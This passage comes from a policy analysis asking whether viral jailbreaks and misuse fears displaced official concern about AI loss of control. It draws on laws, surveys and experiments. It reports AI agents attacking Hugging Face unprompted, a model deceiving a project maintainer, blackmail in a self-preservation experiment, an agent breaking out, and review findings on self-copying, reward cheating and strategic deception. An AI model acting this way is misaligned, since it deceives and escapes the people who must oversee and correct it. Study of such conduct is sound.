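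The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did more for alignment research than either of these documents. It committed the government to supporting research on interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). According to a wiki article, *AI Action Plan*, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) was to run a programme on all three subjects with CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Science Foundation.

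Research of this kind could help against both misuse and loss of control. A robust model withstands attacks, and interpretability might reveal a hidden goal. But a research programme sets no threshold at which anyone must stop. AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures in the plan, and describes the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to companies. The plan did not require developers to show that their models were under control.

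### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the new names seem to fit the view that AI risk is mainly misuse. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

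Two years earlier, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Kyle put misuse first, but the subjects he ruled out, bias and free speech, fall under societal harms. He also said that the institute's work would not change. That has largely been true of its work on loss of control. Its 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 was one of the most detailed studies of misalignment by any government.

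In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. CAISI would test for "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for foreign influence in other countries' AI systems.

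The word "demonstrable" puts loss of control at a disadvantage, since there is still no real case of it to show. But the American centre did not drop the subject entirely, as the Action Plan gave the centre a role in DARPA's programme on control a month later.

Neither Kyle nor Lutnick gave jailbreaks as a reason. Kyle talked about criminals and hostile states, and Lutnick about censorship and American competitiveness. Jailbreaks might have influenced the officials who advised them, but their stated reasons point to national security and a reaction against work on bias.

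### What state committees wrote about

Many American states set up committees to study AI before legislating, and the reports from these committees are easier to compare with one another. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for committees in all 50 states, found them in 31, and analysed the 18 that had published a report. Vermont's report dates from 2020, and the others came out after ChatGPT's release.

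The researchers compared these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents and sorted into 24 categories. For each category, they calculated the share of state reports and the share of research documents that mentioned it, even briefly.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
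| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 37% | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

A chi-squared test, which measures whether two sets of counts differ more than chance would explain, gave a value of 40.04 and a p-value of 0.015. If the two groups of documents really had the same concerns, a difference this large would turn up about 1.5 per cent of the time. (The paper's text gives 13 per cent instead of 16 for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but only the table's figure corresponds to a whole number of reports, namely three.)

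None of the 18 committees mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which is the clearest evidence so far that officials leave out misalignment. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each report had had a 48 per cent chance of mentioning the risk, the probability of all 18 omitting it would have been about 1 in 130,000.

But the committees also wrote little about the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the reports significantly underemphasised severe but unlikely scenarios. The committees wrote about fraud and disinformation roughly as often as researchers did, and about unequal performance much more often. They seem to have emphasised everyday harms over catastrophes, rather than misuse over misalignment.

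Only about three of the 18 reports mentioned security weaknesses in AI systems, the category jailbreaks fit best. If jailbreaks had shaped the committees' thinking, these weaknesses should have come up often. The committees paid so little attention to hackers and weapons that fear of misuse could hardly have distracted them from misalignment.

Enthusiasm about AI is a more likely influence. In almost every sector, the reports covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they mentioned no risks for agriculture. This emphasis resembles the optimism Leach found in the Senate. Many of the people the committees heard from also came from industry, including 19 of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report.

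The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to the committees. They chose research documents written to classify AI risks, which therefore mention more of them. Some state reports were only five pages long, and many dealt mainly with how the state itself should use AI. One researcher matched the risks to the categories, consulting colleagues when necessary. The chi-squared test also assumes independent counts, but a single report can add to many categories. These problems make the exact p-value doubtful, but they do not account for a count of zero.

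California shows that whether a government addresses loss of control depends heavily on which experts it asks. The state's 2023 report on generative AI is one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. Two years later, SB 53 listed AI evading control as one of three routes to catastrophe. The legislature credited a different group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which studied the most advanced models.

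### From one draft to the next

The wording of a law is good evidence of what legislators agreed to prioritize, but poor evidence of why. The legislative findings in SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together, as risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". They cite an expert report and testimony but no jailbreak. This is only slight evidence against the idea that a jailbreak inspired the law, because legislators rarely record every news story that influenced them.

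Comparing successive versions of a text is more informative. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act's list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but the amendment removed this. Under the original act, a company would have had to report an agent that acted on its own if the episode suggested a danger of critical harm. Now it will have to report one only if the agent causes serious harm or deceives the developer in the way the law describes.

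The same amendment also removed "unauthorized use" of a model and critical failures of technical controls, the two items most likely to have covered a jailbreak. The negotiation reduced coverage of both misuse and loss of control, so it is not good evidence that one gave way to the other. The new wording is largely California's, and the most likely explanation is that the governor wanted rules that matched another large state's and required less of companies.

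The federal orders changed in a similar way. Biden's 2023 order covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems evading human control, whereas Trump's order of June 2026 provides for tests of hacking ability only. The newer order therefore leaves out biological weapons as well as evading control. An order written in response to jailbreaks would probably have kept biological weapons, because people who demonstrate jailbreaks often focus on them. Fear of Mythos better explains the focus on hacking. The Fable 5 jailbreak cannot have influenced the order, because the jailbreak happened later.

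## Does worry about one AI risk reduce worry about another?

Laws and hearings show what officials decided, but little about how people react when one danger becomes vivid. Crowding out could start with that reaction, if an official who becomes more afraid of hackers also becomes less afraid of AI systems escaping control. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly on climate change, and political scientists have tested a version of it on AI. In most of these studies, when a second danger became prominent, people's worry about the first did not fall much, although they often paid less attention to it.

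### Limited worry or limited attention?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that Weber and Whitmarsh each found support for it in the 2008 recession, which displaced concern about the climate. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes a study of Argentine farmers in which greater worry about climate change went with less worry about politics.

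The covid-19 pandemic was a harder test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Although the country was still in lockdown, 55 per cent chose climate change as the bigger future threat to the world, and 33 per cent chose covid-19.

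Attention to climate change did fall. In the same study, the share of UK tweets in the sample containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. The total number of tweets would have had to more than double to keep the number about climate steady. Spisak, State and colleagues found that Americans shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook as covid-19 spread (*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, 2022).

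Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about covid-19 and paid more attention to it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

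These results don't rule out crowding out, which is a loss of attention. An official could stay just as worried about misalignment while spending less time on it. Less attention might also eventually reduce worry. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. But covid-19 drew far more attention than any jailbreak. The word "covid" appeared in about 1.5 per cent of the UK tweets, roughly ten times the share that "climate" had before the pandemic. If the pandemic barely changed how worried people were about the climate, a viral jailbreak is unlikely to make them less worried about another AI risk.

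Worry can also spread from one threat to related ones, which psychologists call affect generalisation. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those whom the war had affected least. The survey took place only once, so anxious people may simply have given high answers to both questions. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less when the researchers mentioned covid-19 or Russian aggression than when they mentioned only the climate.

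One worry might reduce another without the reverse being true. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, studied surveys from 31 European countries using the Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe how species affect each other's numbers. A simple version for two worries looks like this:

dE/dt = E(a + bE + cM)

The model has one equation for how fast concern about the environment changes and another for concern about the economy. Each equation includes the effect of the other concern, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Sotis found that growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy.

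Misuse is a more familiar and immediate worry than loss of control. If the two worries are related in the same way as worries about the economy and the environment, fear of misuse could reduce fear of loss of control even though the reverse never happens. A study that tested only whether fear of loss of control reduces fear of misuse would miss this effect.

### What headlines about AI catastrophe did to other worries

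The best experiments on AI mainly test the reverse effect, whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Critics have complained since 2023 that it does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people recruited online. Their three studies covered 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

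Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

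| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
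| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three would probably look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05.

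The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The third study was larger and found no such drop. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, which would rule out a drop as large as 0.42, at least among Americans. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks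 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones.

These experiments bear on jailbreaks only indirectly. The claim is that a near-term worry displaces a more distant one, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the reverse. If Sotis's pattern applies to AI, we would expect their result even if fear of misuse reduces fear of loss of control. Their participants also read text, which may affect people less than watching a chatbot plan a kidnapping. And they were members of the public, who, unlike policymakers, don't have to divide a committee's time between subjects.

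The "immediate risks" in the study also went beyond misuse to include biased decisions and job losses. The published article's regressions cover only the effects of the existential headlines, but one group read only about immediate risks. Because the data are public, someone could still check whether the immediate-risk headlines reduced concern about existential risk.

### The distraction argument

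*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal version of the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their proposals. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

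Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains that better. They doubt that politicians concentrated on future AI, since California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks while signing several about deepfakes. They also reject the premise that a focus on future AI would distract from current harms, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another, and a rule aimed at current harms may reduce future ones too.

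They accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but do little to reduce existential risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. But its main point is that evidence is missing, and critics could answer it by providing some.

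Swoboda and colleagues also draw on data showing that Google searches about AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of existential risk increased. Funders kept supporting organisations that work on current harms. In a statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most related topics. It seemed to reduce interest in copyright slightly and to increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The model's results are weak evidence because they depend on the unlikely assumption that no hidden factor drove several kinds of search at once.

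Some officials have used the distraction argument to put misuse first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it identified were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are mostly forms of misuse. The committee did not rule out catastrophes but thought they were less likely, and it ranked the risks on that judgement rather than in response to a jailbreak.

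### What the public worries about

The Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 1,063 Americans surveyed in October 2025. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

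Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Weapons are the theme closest to misuse and existential risk is the closest to loss of control, so the test suggests that misuse is easier to campaign on than loss of control.

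The study can't show that worry about one risk crowds out worry about another. People had to choose between messages, so one theme could gain only if another lost, however worried people were about both. Each theme also had only three messages, so a badly written one could have a large effect on the theme's average. Removing one poorly rated message about an AI therapist raised the average for mental health to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling.

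Trippenbach and colleagues think that concern about everyday harms can create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. As evidence, they note that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about AI and suicide became prominent in late August 2025. Their message test did not examine whether attention to one AI risk helps with others.

No published poll appears to have asked people to choose directly between misuse and loss of control. The closest is an October 2025 survey of Americans that covered 16 concerns about AI. *Study Report*, written by Travis M. and published by Clearer Thinking, reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest. Scams and authoritarian control are clearly misuse, and misinformation often is.

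In other polls, the two worries are closer together. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey of more than 4,400 American adults, 77 per cent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Futurism reports that 67 per cent in the same poll thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) lists malicious use, a lack of control and regulation, and inaccurate information among the main reasons Americans gave for calling AI unsafe.

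"Control" is ambiguous in these polls. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 17 per cent gave people's ability to control AI as their main reason for rating its risks as high, and 18 per cent gave AI's effect on accurate information. One man who cited control said that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about slow governments, which is different from worrying that an AI system will resist being shut down.

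Many people may also doubt that AI can act on its own. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 40.3 per cent of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but most saw it as having limited agency. Someone who sees AI this way has good reason to look for the person responsible after seeing a jailbreak.

### Experiments on officials

Public opinion is an imperfect guide to what officials think. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared how the American public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. Public interest in AI tended to precede policymakers' interest, but the public had no special influence on how much policymakers discussed AI's ethical implications.

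The best experiment on officials took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly sent each legislator a story, expert information or basic facts about the think tank. The emails also emphasised either economic and international competition or ethical and social issues, making six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

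Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended a webinar. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent compared with the basic email, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective.

Stories can therefore get legislators' attention, which is necessary for the claim about jailbreaks to hold. But they worked no better than facts, so a vivid jailbreak might get no more attention than a dull report. Legislators were also as interested in ethical issues as in economic ones, and the Williams story involves no hacker or terrorist. A good story about misalignment might therefore interest them as much as one about misuse.

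The experiment measured legislators' interest in learning about AI, not which risks they put first. In a follow-up survey reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators and got answers from 129 offices, about 2 per cent. They asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks and how legislators would balance ethics and human rights against innovation. Neither question distinguishes worry about misuse from worry about loss of control.

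No published study appears to have shown officials a jailbreak and measured whether their priorities changed. One practical obstacle is the number of officials needed. The drop in Hoes and Gilardi's second study was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. If officials' answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 556 officials in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of that size. That total is more than eight times the 129 people who answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues. With a sample of 129, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 1.2 points or more, which is larger than any effect the headlines had.

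An email experiment could get around this, because it counts clicks rather than survey answers. Researchers could send half the legislators a story about a jailbreak and the other half a neutral message about AI, then offer everyone two fact sheets, one on misuse and one on loss of control. If the jailbreak story led more people to open the misuse sheet and fewer to open the loss-of-control sheet, that would be the first direct evidence of crowding out among officials.

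## What else could explain a focus on misuse, and is that focus a mistake?

Officials might concentrate on misuse even if they had never seen a jailbreak. Police and security agencies look for human culprits, rivalry with China draws attention to foreign attackers, companies influence what officials hear, and misuse may be better documented than other AI risks. Each of these causes would have slightly different effects from jailbreaks, so researchers can partly tell them apart.

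### Agencies and laws that look for a culprit

In September 2026 Senator Hawley asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, about AI models that had gone rogue, which is a question about misalignment. Patel answered in terms of misuse, saying the bureau should pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he also objected to punishing someone who built a model lawfully if a criminal later changed it.

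American hacking law gives the FBI little to pursue besides misuse, because it usually requires proof of a person's intent. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Ohm telling senators that reports on the Hugging Face attack would "read like a criminal indictment" if they said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent". But no employee ordered the attack. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court similarly ruled that an AI agent cannot break hacking law, though a person can. One lawyer told Johnson that intent may become easier to prove, because after several such attacks a company can hardly claim it didn't know what its agents might do.

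The habit of looking for a person to blame is older than chatbots. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how, after an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver.

Security agencies were also framing AI as a security matter before any jailbreak went viral. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They compared a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with Biden's 2023 executive order. Military themes made up 10.67 per cent of the coded passages in the report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while regulation made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. The report, which mentions China 696 times, came out three years before ChatGPT, and the order came out after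 a year of viral jailbreaks. If jailbreaks had created the security framing, the order should have had the larger share of military themes.

The comparison rests on very few documents, and both the president and the type of agency changed between them. A better test would compare how agencies with different jobs describe the same incident. If the FBI and a civilian testing centre differed as much in describing an AI agent's escape as in describing a jailbreak, their jobs would explain more of the difference than the jailbreak did. Patel's answer is only suggestive, because a criminal altering a lawful model is also what Congress had seen at the April demonstration.

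### Rivalry with China

A government that sees AI as a contest with a foreign power has reason to worry about theft, spying and cyberattacks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who recalled that their private conversations with senior Biden officials always came back to China. The officials also worried about misinformation and job losses, but beating China mattered more to them.

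Companies have used the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google stressed global competition or national security when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The paper argues that this creates a nearly irresistible case against meaningful regulation of any kind. If so, rivalry with China better explains why governments do little about AI risk in general than why they prefer one risk to another. The Biden officials in those conversations served an administration whose executive order covered AI evading human control.

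If rivalry between countries explains the focus on misuse, policymakers should worry much more about foreign spies than about domestic fraudsters. The Fable 5 order, which shut out foreign nationals, fits that pattern. Comparing countries is another test, because viral jailbreaks reach all of them but only some are competing for the lead in AI. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, whereas its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. That difference is hard to attribute to jailbreaks, but two institutes are too few to show that rivalry caused it.

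### What companies tell officials, and what they keep back

Officials who know they lack expertise tend to ask those who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI they often turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that those companies also do much of the research that officials might use to check the companies' advice.

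AI companies' influence doesn't clearly favour a focus on misuse. A company benefits when people blame its users, and OpenAI did blame a teenager for getting round its filters. But company leaders have also warned loudly about loss of control. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the opposite complaint, that AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of "speculative 'existential' risks" to decide for everyone else how much danger is acceptable. In the Senate hearings Leach studied, industry representatives mainly expressed optimism.

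Companies benefit more clearly from being able to keep some incidents private. Anyone with an account can find a jailbreak and post it, but when an agent misbehaves inside a laboratory, only the laboratory may know. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call the danger "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the problems they happen to learn about, while those that developers conceal stay unregulated. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

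On this explanation, jailbreaks would matter because outsiders can see them, rather than because they are frightening. If a law forced companies to report misaligned behaviour, officials should then pay more attention to it, even if jailbreaks stayed as common and vivid as before. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this prediction, since the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing followed a voluntary disclosure by OpenAI.

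### Perhaps misuse is simply better documented

Officials may focus on misuse because people do misuse AI. PYMNTS, for example, covers a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported and that appeared to have Chinese state backing. Until July 2026 there was no comparable case of AI agents attacking a company on their own initiative.

If officials respond to evidence, their priorities should change when the evidence changes, as they did in September 2026. A jailbreak that reveals no new danger should not change them. The Fable 5 order suggests that officials reacted to alarm instead, if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Officials disputed that, so even this case doesn't clearly show whether they were responding to evidence or alarm.

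All four causes would explain a focus on misuse, but only this one would also justify it, so it matters how good the evidence about loss of control is.

### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The case for putting misuse first is that it is better documented and easier to act on. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues give this view some support in their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster.

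The review assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. It took these properties from earlier writing on the subject. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each experiment measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They marked each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote.

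Fixed rules then converted the marks into an overall rating for each study. A single "insufficient" made a study speculative, whatever its other marks. Otherwise, mostly "reasonable" marks made it strong evidence, and mostly "caution" marks made it weak evidence. Anthropic's blackmail experiment got three "caution" marks when assessed as evidence of self-preservation, partly because the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive.

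The researchers also worked out what stricter and more lenient scorers might have concluded.

| Property | Assessments | Strict | Review's verdict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
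| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Cheating to get a reward | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing its own situation | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

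Only deception remains at least weakly plausible even under the strictest scoring. The evidence leaned the other way on just one property, "knowing its own situation", which includes recognising a test. No study was rated "reasonable" on whether its result would hold in the real world, so the verdict mostly reflects weak experiments rather than experiments that looked for danger and found none. Evidence on the most dangerous abilities may never be strong, because nobody can responsibly let a model try to spread across the internet.

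Three of the six authors, including Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, so their modest verdict goes against their employer's position. They also chose studies partly by how influential the studies were, which probably favoured striking results. Both points make the verdict more believable as evidence against alarm.

But the review only weakly supports putting misuse first, because it did not rate the evidence on misuse by the same rules. By those rules, many jailbreak demonstrations might get a "caution" or worse for whether they predict real attacks. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5's deception of a real project's maintainer. Those were incidents, not controlled studies, but they did not happen in the kind of contrived scenario for which the review marked down earlier experiments.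 A new review would probably rate the evidence on cheating and deception higher.

Priorities should also depend on more than how well each risk is documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity. Suppose an official could cut the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, saving 50 lives on average. The same money might instead slightly reduce the chance of a loss of control that would kill 10 million. A reduction of one in a million would save 10 lives on average, and one in 100,000 would save 100. The better choice depends on which of these reductions the money would achieve, and nobody can measure that difference.

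### Can governments afford to wait?

Critics of the focus on misuse argue that filtering users' requests for cyberattacks does nothing to stop an agent that starts one unasked. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had no public users whose requests could be filtered. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that rules must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise warn that checks before release miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use.

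Casper and colleagues' other argument is about timing. They argue that a determined opponent can dispute any evidence and that nobody can prove anything about the future. They compare demands for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spread doubt about known dangers to delay regulation.

The danger of waiting depends on whether people could recover from a first failure. Koçak and colleagues compare the views of two AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, on this point. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have after earlier breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance. More data on today's models won't settle their disagreement, because it is about systems that don't exist yet.

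Defenders of the misuse focus can reply that the argument against waiting applies to any catastrophe someone can imagine. Uuk and colleagues accept that a society would exhaust its resources if it tried to prevent them all. They propose spending steadily on better tests, without dismissing loss of control or taking money from risks with stronger evidence. Officials do not apply a strict standard of proof to misuse either. They already write rules about AI-assisted biological weapons, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins treat as a crisis still to come.

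Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, though they think alignment without this effect is possible in principle. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to a terrorist, so anyone who wants more work on misalignment has a reason to keep safeguards against misuse by users.

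### Should AI be a security matter?

In what scholars call securitisation, a political actor persuades an audience that something threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. A government could treat AI this way without focusing on misuse, since it could also see an uncontrollable AI system as a threat to national security. In practice, securitisation and a focus on misuse often go together because security agencies are used to controlling access.

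A third group of critics objects to controlling access. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published during the Fable 5 shutdown, argues that restrictions give a few companies and agencies control over AI while software stays insecure. It cites an estimate that openly available models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction gains little time. Mythos can find flaws faster than people can repair them, yet the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main cyber defence agency.

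Governments may not be trustworthy guardians of such models. Dean Ball observes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that a company wants to fix the flaws in its software, while a government may keep flaws secret to use them for spying. A panicked response to Mythos could therefore give control to governments, the only legitimate actors with a reason to leave software insecure.

The best reply is that it is much easier to patch software than to protect people from biological threats. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a few weeks' head start may be enough to repair code, but vaccines and protective equipment take far longer. The Stimson article itself accepts that temporary limits on Mythos may have been right.

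Concentrated power could also harm the cause of people who worry about misalignment. In *Locked Down*, Leicht notes that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack, and that many people would have trusted an intelligence agency much less. If AI oversight becomes classified, outside researchers lose the chance to correct it. Leicht had earlier argued, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, that AI's move into national security was avoidable, but *Locked Down* treats it as inevitable and looks for ways to share power.

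This worry has some historical support. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the scholar Nathan Sears, who found that in the 20th century concern for national security repeatedly won out over efforts to protect humanity as a whole. But selfish measures can have wider benefits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government making AI companies protect their model weights from China, which would also keep the weights from terrorists and might stop AI progress from accelerating uncontrollably. They conclude that the result depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which threat it fears. Fear of dangerous AI can lead to cooperation, whereas fear of losing a race makes it harder.

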